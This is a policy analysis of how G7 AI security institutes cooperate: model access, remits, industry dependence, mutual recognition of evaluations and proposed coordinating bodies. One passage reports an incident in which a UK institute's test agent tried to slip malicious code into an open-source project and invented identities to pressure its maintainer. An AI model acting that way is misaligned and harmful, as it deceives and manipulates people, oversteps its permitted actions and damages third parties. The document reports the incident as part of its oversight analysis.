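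An American export order would create a harder problem. If the Commission demanded access to a model on sale in the EU and the Commerce Department then forbade the developer to give foreigners access, the developer would have to break either EU or US law. It might withdraw the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from that version but leave the AI Office with nothing to test. Similarly, a British statute could oblige companies that sell in the UK to cooperate with UK AISI, but it couldn't force the US government to let an unreleased model leave the country.

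UK AISI's voluntary arrangements have sometimes given it earlier access than a legal power would. A developer has less to fear from an institute that can't fine it, and may show the institute an unfinished model. But the developer can withdraw access at any time, for instance just after an embarrassing result. A law guaranteeing access on release, combined with voluntary testing beforehand, would at least limit how long a company or a foreign government could keep an institute waiting.

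Legal powers could also make findings harder to exchange. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission must protect confidential information that it obtains from companies. It may share this information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. UK AISI, US CAISI and Japan AISI are not regulators, so it is doubtful that they qualify. The AI Office could therefore hold the most detailed evidence about a model in the Network but be unable to share it with the experts best placed to check it.

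## Limits of remit, membership and political support

Even with full access to every model, the institutes would test only part of what the G7 governments call responsible AI. They concentrate on safety and security, while other authorities handle most questions of fairness, privacy and human rights. In 2025 the British and American institutes and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

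### Principles and remits

The table sets seven common principles against the remits of the G7 bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Main remit | Partly covered | Mostly the job of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Safety, security | Transparency of test results | Privacy (data protection regulator); fairness and human rights (equality regulator, ministries); accountability (courts, sector regulators) |
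| US CAISI | Security, and safety risks that testers can demonstrate | Transparency of test results | Privacy, fairness, accountability and human rights (courts, other federal agencies, states) |
| Japan AISI | Guidance on safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency | Human rights, under the heading of "human-centric" AI | Accountability (ministries); enforcement of privacy law (privacy commission) |
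| Canadian institute | Safety, security | Transparency of test results | Privacy (privacy commissioner); fairness and human rights (human rights commission); accountability (courts) |
| INESIA | Safety, security | Transparency of test results | Privacy (data protection authority); fairness and human rights (Defender of Rights); accountability (AI Act authorities, courts) |
| German institute | Safety, security | Nothing confirmed; the later remit is undecided | Privacy (data protection authorities); fairness, accountability and human rights (AI Act authorities, anti-discrimination agency, courts) |
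| EU AI Office | Safety, security, transparency and accountability of general-purpose model developers | Fairness and human rights, where a model creates a systemic risk | Privacy (data protection authorities); most AI products (national authorities) |

"Transparency of test results" is much narrower than the OECD principle of transparency. When an institute publishes its test settings and scores, it helps other testers, but not a person who wants to challenge an AI system's decision.

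Some principles are also hard to test by running a model. Accountability depends on who answers for a system when it fails, which testers cannot learn by prompting the model. Privacy is partly testable. In the 2025 exercises the institutes checked whether agents leaked personal data, but not whether the developer had a right to collect the data. The closest the Network has come to a shared position on fairness is its agreement that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, on the grounds that safeguards may work differently from place to place. The UK AI Security Institute published the agreement in February 2026. But a bank could use a model whose safeguards work equally well in every language and still treat some customers unfairly.

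Even perfect cooperation among the institutes would save little work for a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it. Suppose a bank uses the same model to assess loan applicants in Frankfurt and Toronto. The institutes may have thoroughly tested the model's hacking skills, but those tests would not measure whether it wrongly rejects more women than men. In Frankfurt, the bank would deal with the financial supervisor BaFin, which, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, keeps its role in the financial sector under the AI Act. In Toronto, it would deal with Canadian regulators, none of which belongs to the Network.

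### What the new names changed

When the UK founded its institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones (The Independent). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. He told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

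These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's, but they fit the institute's best-known tests. In 2024 it tested American models for skills in biology, hacking and software development, but published no comparable test for bias. The new name therefore probably changed the institute's promises more than the work of most of its testers.

Some of the institute's work did change. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, covering crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and pointed to other programmes in his department that deal with discrimination. But he still allowed that danger could come "from the models themselves", without a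 malicious user, so "security" in the British institute's name still covers loss of control, which most researchers would call a safety problem.

The American change of June 2025 went further, but much of the task list stayed the same. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complains of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, which sounds like a complete break with the past. Yet US CAISI would stay inside NIST, write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a comment for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this the continuation of the "core mission under a new name". According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government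 Taskforce*, the old institute's government taskforce on national security testing also kept growing under the new one.

The new tasks mostly concern competition with other countries. US CAISI assesses rivals' models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and tracks the state of international AI competition. Under Lutnick's statement, it must also resist burdensome foreign regulation. His instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" may narrow its research too. His examples omit loss of control, which the EU's code of practice covers. Carvao (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

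In both countries a minister could make these changes by announcement, without a vote in the legislature. Wählisch sees this as a warning for Germany and recommends stable funding, public research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The ten members stayed the same, but their main work has since moved from joint exercises to written guidance.

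The new name also describes a less demanding agreement. Members of a measurement network only have to agree on how to test for dangers, without the agreement on what is dangerous that a safety network should presumably have.

### Whether the narrower remit helped

The best argument for the narrower remit is that the United States is still a member. US CAISI's instructions from Lutnick would make it hard to justify belonging to a group that promoted common regulation, but it could justify belonging to one that worked on measurement. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says it will use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

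In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) describe the renamings as part of a wider turn from safety to innovation and national competition, and regret how little the G7 leaders said about advanced AI in June 2025. But they list joint research on evaluation among the "low-hanging fruit", because it doesn't require a country to give up a competitive advantage. On this view, a technical network is the kind of cooperation most likely to survive competition between governments.

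Critics reply that the cooperation survived by giving up much of its purpose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change at UK AISI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research group critical of large technology companies, saw the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more broadly that the move to "security" took civil society's concerns out of scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge AI systems. It also calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

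The point about joint testing has some support, since the published accounts of both 2025 exercises list no American participants. But "nominal" is too strong, because the United States hosted a meeting after those exercises and supplied the main source for the joint guidance, which the Network completed three months after the paper appeared. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* had forecast that a Trump presidency could undermine the institutes' cooperation. So far the United States has stayed in the Network but changed the focus of the cooperation.

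The criticism about values is harder to answer. All the G7 governments have endorsed principles on fairness, privacy and human rights, yet the institutes' joint work now does very little to advance those principles. Other regulators in each country already deal with these subjects and know them better, but they have no equivalent of the Network for comparing how they test advanced models.

Germany now has to make the same choice. The industry association Bitkom wants the German institute to study only systemic threats from frontier models, according to Wählisch, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a remit that also covers privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in hospitals and workplaces. The government has announced a broader second phase without saying how broad. Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty may make developers reluctant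 to share unreleased models with a research partner that could later move closer to regulation.

### Uneven seats and budgets

France is represented in the Network by both its own institute and the EU, while Germany and Italy are represented only by the EU. The AI Office can represent them fairly well on general-purpose models, since it supervises the developers for the whole EU, but it is less suited to representing their security interests. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, as Pralle and colleagues point out, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market rather than on any one country. If a model could help someone attack the German power grid specifically, the AI Office would not be the obvious body to assess it.

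Germany is likely to get closer to the Network soon. Its joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its new institute should join the Network, and by August 2026 the institute's staff were already in contact with the British and French institutes and the AI Office. Italy has announced nothing similar.

Germany and Italy did, however, nominate members to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated members, but the United States is not on the published list. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse policy, so a seat helps a government learn about the evidence but gives it no say in how the institutes test.

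Funding matters at least as much as membership. The Canadian institute's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of UK AISI's budget. If a full set of tests on one frontier model took five people three weeks, and the leading developers released 20 such models a year, testing them all would take 300 person-weeks, or nearly seven people working full time. UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could do this and still have plenty of people for research. An institute with ten testers would have about three left for all its other work.

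Small institutes therefore do better to specialise. The Canadian team's work in Farsi, for example, produced a finding about clumsy agents that a larger institute testing only in English would have missed. Canada, France and Singapore have also each written a paper on one of the Network's open questions, which costs far less than testing every new model. Small institutes can also use Inspect, the free British testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already run their tests on it.

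Tests of dangerous agents are harder to take on because the institute also has to contain the agents. In July 2026 even UK AISI failed to do this. Wählisch describes how one of its agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access but had not actively monitored it. Its own staff found the problem and published an account that other institutes can learn from. A small institute without a dedicated security team would probably be wise to leave such tests to a partner.

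Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany builds up its institute, its ability to foresee risks from advanced AI will depend substantially on what foreign partners choose to share. Smaller members can also end up adopting methods they had little part in designing, such as those the joint guidance took from NIST.

### Dependence on the companies

Critics have worried about the institutes' closeness to industry almost from the beginning. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises the fear of "regulatory capture", in which a public body comes to serve the companies it should scrutinise. The institutes are exposed to this risk because most need a developer's goodwill to test an unreleased model. Wählisch adds that an institute may soften its criticism to protect future access, while the company can cite the government's tests in its publicity without disclosing the results.

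Companies also help design the institutes and their methods. OpenAI registered in August 2026 as a lobbyist for the creation of the German institute, offering its experience from abroad, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). NIST develops measurement guidelines with a consortium that grew to more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits and local governments, MeriTalk reports. Neither fact is evidence of capture, though a company that wants an institute presumably expects to benefit from it. A developer may simply prefer a competent tester, and NIST could hardly write useful guidance on frontier models without the people who build them.

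Defenders reasonably reply that the institutes depend on companies for access but not for money, so a developer can't cut their budgets. Iyer notes that government status gives the institutes some leverage with uncooperative companies. The institutes' lack of enforcement powers also makes developers more willing to show them unreleased models.

This reply explains why institutes stay close to developers, but not how outsiders could tell whether they had become too close. Publishing every serious finding after a fixed delay, with the developer's response, would help outsiders judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another approach for Britain: UK AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms. The institute would then have valuable work even if a developer refused it access. But it would need a wider mandate, and many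 of the firms would themselves be selling tests to the developers.

### Measurements without thresholds

The Network's members have agreed on eight points about good evaluation, but none of them sets a limit on the capabilities a model may have. A critic could fairly say that the institutes have agreed on how to evaluate models but not on which results should cause concern.

The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that if the institutes agree on the steps of a good evaluation and then "implement them in their domestic regulatory regimes, that would be a standard". It compares this to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material by common procedures. Under its proposal, governments would settle more general policy at AI summits.

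The second step is the weak one, because no institute in the G7 apart from the AI Office has a regulatory regime in which to implement anything. The nuclear comparison also makes the Network look stronger than it is. Countries sign binding agreements that let the IAEA's inspectors in, while the Network's members have promised one another only what each considers appropriate.

Another reply is that the institutes should not set thresholds. Wählisch considers decisions about acceptable risk political, and wants scientific findings to be independent of the ministry in charge. Someone still has to act on those findings, however, and Wählisch asks which German authority could demand a correction if the new institute found a serious threat, and when it would have to involve the AI Office or tell the public. The government has not yet answered these questions, which are more urgent than a common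 G7 threshold.

### Effects on rules and compliance work

There is no public case in which cooperation among the institutes led a G7 country to change a binding rule or spared a company from repeating a test or filing.

The best documented case of influence on a national text is Japan's. Iyer, summarising a 2024 comparison of the first institutes, reports that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that follows the American framework can therefore expect to recognise much of the Japanese one. But NIST published its framework ten months before the American institute existed, and Japan issued its guidelines only two months after founding Japan AISI. The two institutes' crosswalk came later and described an existing similarity. Both texts are also voluntary, so the case shows one agency's document shaping another country's advice, not institutes changing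 a law.

Cooperation has had clearer effects on the institutes than on developers. The institutes share software, have found errors in one another's methods and now have common guidance, which probably saves them some duplicated effort. The evidence so far suggests that developers have not had a similar saving. In the most advanced example of joint work, the British and American institutes examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, but each ran its own tests and neither accepted the other's results in place of its own. Each company therefore had two government evaluations instead of one, although the comparison was scientifically useful and the companies may have had to make fewer separate arrangements.

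*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes cross-border recognition of national risk assessments as one of the Network's purposes. Two years after the launch, no member has publicly accepted another's assessment for a legal purpose.

Some of this silence may be because developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office in confidence. The Office could already have accepted a British test as evidence without anyone outside knowing. It has also had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so a practice has had very little time to develop. The first solid evidence that the cooperation reduces compliance work would be a published decision in which the Office relied on another institute's evaluation of a risk and asked the developer for nothing further on it.

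## Proposals for mutual recognition and a G7 coordinating body

The AI Office could decide on its own to accept a British evaluation of a single model. Mutual recognition would go further, because both sides would promise in advance to accept each other's evaluations. In 2024, *Safer together* named this as a possible benefit of the Network, since once one institute had tested a model, the others would accept the result.

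No G7 member has publicly made such a promise for frontier models. In autumn 2026, however, several proposed closer coordination, and some of their proposals would bring recognition slightly nearer.

### What recognition would require

Two governments would have to settle five things before either could safely promise to accept the other's evaluations:

- a common test method, so that both know what a score measures;
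- proof that the testers are competent;
- access to the evidence behind the score, such as the tasks, settings and logs;
- a rule on how much a model can change before the evaluation lapses;
- a decision on who answers for a mistake in the test.

Governments have solved similar problems for ordinary products through mutual recognition agreements. Each government designates the laboratories it vouches for, often after an accreditation body has checked them against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard on laboratories' competence. The other government can challenge a laboratory it doesn't trust, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the product. But a developer may update an AI model several times a year, while a product such as an electric kettle stays the same from one batch to the next.

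### One report from London to Brussels

Suppose UK AISI tests a new model in March 2027, before its release. The first chapter of the institute's report covers exam-style questions on chemistry. The second covers 200 hacking tasks that an AI agent attempted once each, completing 110, or 55%. The developer releases the model in the EU in April and asks the AI Office to accept the report as part of the evaluation that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. In June the developer releases an update.

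| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | The Network's guidance covers the chemistry questions but not the hacking agent | Partly |
| Competent testers | No accreditation for frontier testing, but UK AISI and the AI Office ran hacking tests together in 2025 | Informally |
| Access to evidence | UK AISI could share its logs if the developer agrees | Case by case |
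| Updated models | No common rule | No |
| Responsibility for errors | No agreement between the institutes | No |

The AI Office could check the chemistry chapter against guidance it has endorsed, but it would have to judge the hacking chapter's tools, token limits and prompts without shared guidance. The joint exercise gives it some reason to trust UK AISI's staff, but an official can't cite that experience as certification, and the office would have no such experience with a private laboratory.

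Access to evidence is easy in this example because the developer wants the AI Office to see the report. But a developer that can choose which reports to submit will submit only the favourable ones. A recognition agreement should therefore require the institute to send either every report on a model or none. Sending evidence from Brussels to London would be harder, because the AI Act limits what the Commission can share with foreign bodies that aren't regulators.

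Both sides need a rule they can apply quickly to the June update. They might agree that the old report lapses if the update could be more than five percentage points better at the hacking tasks. UK AISI reruns all 200 tasks. The updated model completes 20 that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one completed, so its score rises by 14 to 124, or 62%. The standard error of the difference is √(20 + 6 − 14²/200)/200, or about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. Since the interval extends above five points, the report lapses and the developer needs a full evaluation.

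This rule would miss any new skill outside the 200 tasks, and it would miss a weaker safeguard if UK AISI had run the tests with safeguards switched off. The EU's code of practice offers a starting point for a better rule. It excuses developers from using outside evaluators when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, but an agreement would still have to define "similar" in a way that both the UK and the EU accept.

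Finally, suppose UK AISI set the token limit too low and missed that the model could carry out a serious attack by itself. Under the AI Act, the developer would still be responsible for the model, whoever tested it. That seems a sensible starting point for a recognition agreement, because the developer knows the model best and decides whether to sell it. The agreement would also need to let the AI Office reopen its decision and require UK AISI to warn its partners when it found a fault in one of its tests.

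In practice, a first mutual recognition agreement would work in only one direction, with the EU accepting evaluation reports from the UK, Canada and Japan. Those three countries don't legally require developers to evaluate frontier models, so they have no requirement that a European report could satisfy. The AI Office might still want an agreement to save staff time, but it would get less in return than a partner in an ordinary trade agreement.

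### The case for a second test

Repeated tests cost money, but they also catch mistakes. Suppose each of two institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If both test for it and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%, compared with 20% if the second institute accepts the first one's report instead of testing.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, and a shared method makes them less so, because two institutes that follow the same flawed instructions will probably miss the same problem. This calculation therefore overstates the benefit of a second test. Repeating a test can still reveal errors, however. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the institutes found the faults in Singapore's answer-extraction software only because three of them had run the same maths test.

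Recognition could also encourage developers to take their models to the most lenient institute. *Safer together* warns that institutes could come to depend on one another for critical safety work and then lose a partner to a political shift or a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to delay sharing models with UK AISI, which shows how quickly this can happen, even between close allies.

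Spot checks would guard against grading errors with less work than a full second test. The AI Office could ask for the logs of 30 of the 200 hacking attempts, chosen at random, and grade them again. If UK AISI had graded 20 of the 200 wrongly, the sample would include at least one of those errors about 97% of the time. Spot checks would not show whether UK AISI had chosen the wrong tasks or made too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, so the AI Office would still have to review the design of the test.

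### Two designs for the Network

Someone would have to run such a system. Two proposals from 2024, both written before the Network's first meeting, describe how the Network could organise itself. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Safer together* draws on a report by The Future Society, a non-profit.

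| | CSIS | *Safer together* |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and secretariat | Influence in proportion to money, staff and expertise, with the US and UK likely to lead | A secretariat that rotates, stays in one country or sits inside a body such as the OECD or UN |
| Division of labour | Mature institutes do more; others make specialised contributions | Institutes specialise by theme but avoid depending on partners for critical work |
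| Membership | Possible entry test of expertise and capacity; partnerships for other countries | Early contact with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a place for civil society |
| Links to regulators and other bodies | A direct line to the AI Office; technical help for the G7 and OECD | Help for the OECD in monitoring the Hiroshima code and AI incidents; selective work with the UN |

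To make regulations interoperable, CSIS wants a common way to measure qualities such as robustness, with each government choosing its own required level, as governments already do for cars and aircraft. It also hopes the institutes could one day play a role like that of the American road-safety agency, whose crash ratings carmakers use in advertising. Microsoft financially supported the study, in which CSIS argues for American leadership partly on the grounds that the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

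Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025. CSIS had hoped the United States would lead, but the change fits its principle that leadership should go to the members that contribute most, since UK AISI has by far the larger budget. That principle would give smaller members less say over methods that their own regulators might later have to accept.

*Safer together* compares three options for the coordinating body's secretariat. A rotating secretariat shares influence fairly but tends to lose institutional knowledge each time it moves. A permanent office in one country provides continuity, but other members may suspect it of favouring its host. An international organisation would have credibility and legal immunity, and members could fund it in proportion to their GDP, but it might respond slowly to new risks and find it harder to work with companies.

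Mutual recognition is a reason to have a permanent office, because someone has to keep track of which testers qualify, which version of a model each report covers and which reports have expired. The OECD could plausibly keep the public part of this register, since it already publishes the Hiroshima reports. The institutes should probably keep the sensitive logs themselves.

Both proposals cover regulators only briefly. CSIS expected that the AI Office might draw on the Network's work when preparing the EU's code of practice, but the code came out in July 2025, a year before the Network finished its first joint guidance. Neither proposal explains how California or a future British regulator would adopt the Network's methods.

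### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September 2026 that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board". The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said a week earlier that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

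An AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would be rather different from the one Solomon described. The FSB coordinates the work of financial regulators, makes recommendations and reviews whether its members follow them. Its recommendations aren't binding, and national supervisors inspect the banks. The AI body would compare the institutes' methods and check their competence, but leave the testing to them. That would meet two of the five conditions for recognition. Solomon's board would test models itself, so it would need computing power, vetted staff and, above all, access to unreleased models.

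Canada has its own reasons to want a seat on the board, which would give it some influence over models that it doesn't build. When the American order of June 2026 cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. That month Canada also announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. The Canadian government has not published a draft charter, budget or list of members for the board.

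### The chair's statement of 20 October

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States and the EU taking part. Afterwards the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese government's provisional translation, the statement described a need for a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information on the models' risks and incidents. The ministers discussed loss of control as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They also discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release.

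Convergent rules can still differ considerably. Members could agree on what counts as an incident and which facts to exchange, while New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and California its 15-day one.

The chair's statement does not create a new G7 institution. Ministers preferred to draw on existing work, including that of the Network, the OECD and standards bodies such as ISO and CEN-CENELEC. Among several options, they also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate channels when a serious and fast-moving problem with a frontier model affected several sectors, but they did not decide to create it.

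The G7 already has four relevant channels: a digital and technology working group, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, a cyber expert group of financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which falls under the foreign ministries. If an institute discovered that a newly released model could break into software used by both banks and hospitals, each channel might receive part of the information, and none would clearly be in charge. A high-level group could choose a lead within hours and decide what to tell the companies.

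G7 coordination would do more to improve crisis response than to ease compliance, because developers would still file the same reports unless the group also agreed on a common form. The G7's technical bodies would have to do most of the work of developing that form.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Three weeks later, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which comes closer than the chair's statement to what mutual recognition needs. In it, governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and tools. They recognised that the Network could help make methods and results more comparable.

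The signatories' most practical promise in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They also plan a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. In the London example, UK AISI would publish its 55% score in the same format as a Canadian score, making the two easier to compare. But it would probably treat the hacking tasks and logs as sensitive, and the AI Office would need to see those before relying on the score.

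Two other passages could matter later. In one, the signatories accept rigorous safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which would let a government recognise a standard from abroad. In the other, they see value in aligning how they classify incidents. They agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines, does not define "non-sensitive" and does not provide for accepting another country's evaluation.

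The published versions also differ slightly. The French and Dutch texts include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The difference may only reflect a late edit, but mutual recognition depends heavily on verification.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more basic objection from the French safety group CeSIA, which thought the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. That is a fair criticism of the declaration as a safety measure. Even without common limits, though, a common reporting format would be useful for interoperability, provided that the signatories adopt it.

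### Who signed in Paris

The Canadian government's list of 9 November names six states, of which only Canada and France belong to the G7. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU are on neither list.

Sources disagree on whether Japan signed the declaration. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for closer cooperation but had not signed. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so Japan most likely joined after the first list came out. Stanciuc counted six states on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch list appeared, which suggests that reporters were using the earlier list. The Dutch list is the better evidence, though confirmation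 from Japan would settle the question.

The missing signatures matter because the AI Office would be the natural first user of a standard report and most of the leading developers are American. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. The companies that signed could help test the reporting format without waiting for the US government.

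### A G7 body or a wider one

A G7 body would be small enough for its eight participants to arrange a call within a day, and it would include the home governments of most leading Western developers. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, argues that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at G7 summits. It also notes that the US government stayed away from the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, so a wider body could easily lose its most important member.

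The G7 has found it harder to agree on frontier AI. Macron announced a platform for common standards at Evian, and the closest thing to it so far is the Paris declaration. Only half of the eight participants have signed the declaration, even by the longer Dutch list. The G7 presidency also changes every year, which creates the same risk of lost momentum that *Safer together* identifies in a rotating secretariat. The United States takes over in January 2027 and will decide how much time the high-level group gets. It had published no AI plans for its presidency by early December.

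Trust within the G7 is weaker than the group's small size suggests, as the American restrictions on access and the stalled "trusted partners" scheme showed. The Network's members have built a more practical kind of trust through joint exercises. Singapore, which is outside the G7, did much of that work.

A wider body would have more legitimacy, because people almost everywhere use these models and most of their governments are not in the G7. It could also include China, whose developers publish many of the best open models. A G7 agreement would not bind those developers, even if one of their models were dangerous. But CSIS warns that a larger group could be less agile and include members without the expertise to contribute. A wide group can agree quickly on general statements. On 21 September, for example, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the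 most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, though France did not sign. Agreeing on who may see the logs of a hacking test would take much longer.

The history of Carney's model, the Financial Stability Board, suggests a middle course. The G7 set it up as the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, and the G20 expanded and renamed it ten years later, after a financial crisis had shown how much the excluded countries mattered. An AI body could also start small, but it would do better to publish its entry conditions from the beginning. Any country whose testers passed the same competence check could then join the recognition scheme, and sensitive evidence would stay with the governments that needed it.

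Britain may try the G20 first. It chairs the group in 2027 and wants to raise international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A high-level G7 group for emergencies would be compatible with that plan. The Network is a better starting point for mutual recognition than either the G7 or the G20, because its members, including the EU's AI Office, already compare test results.
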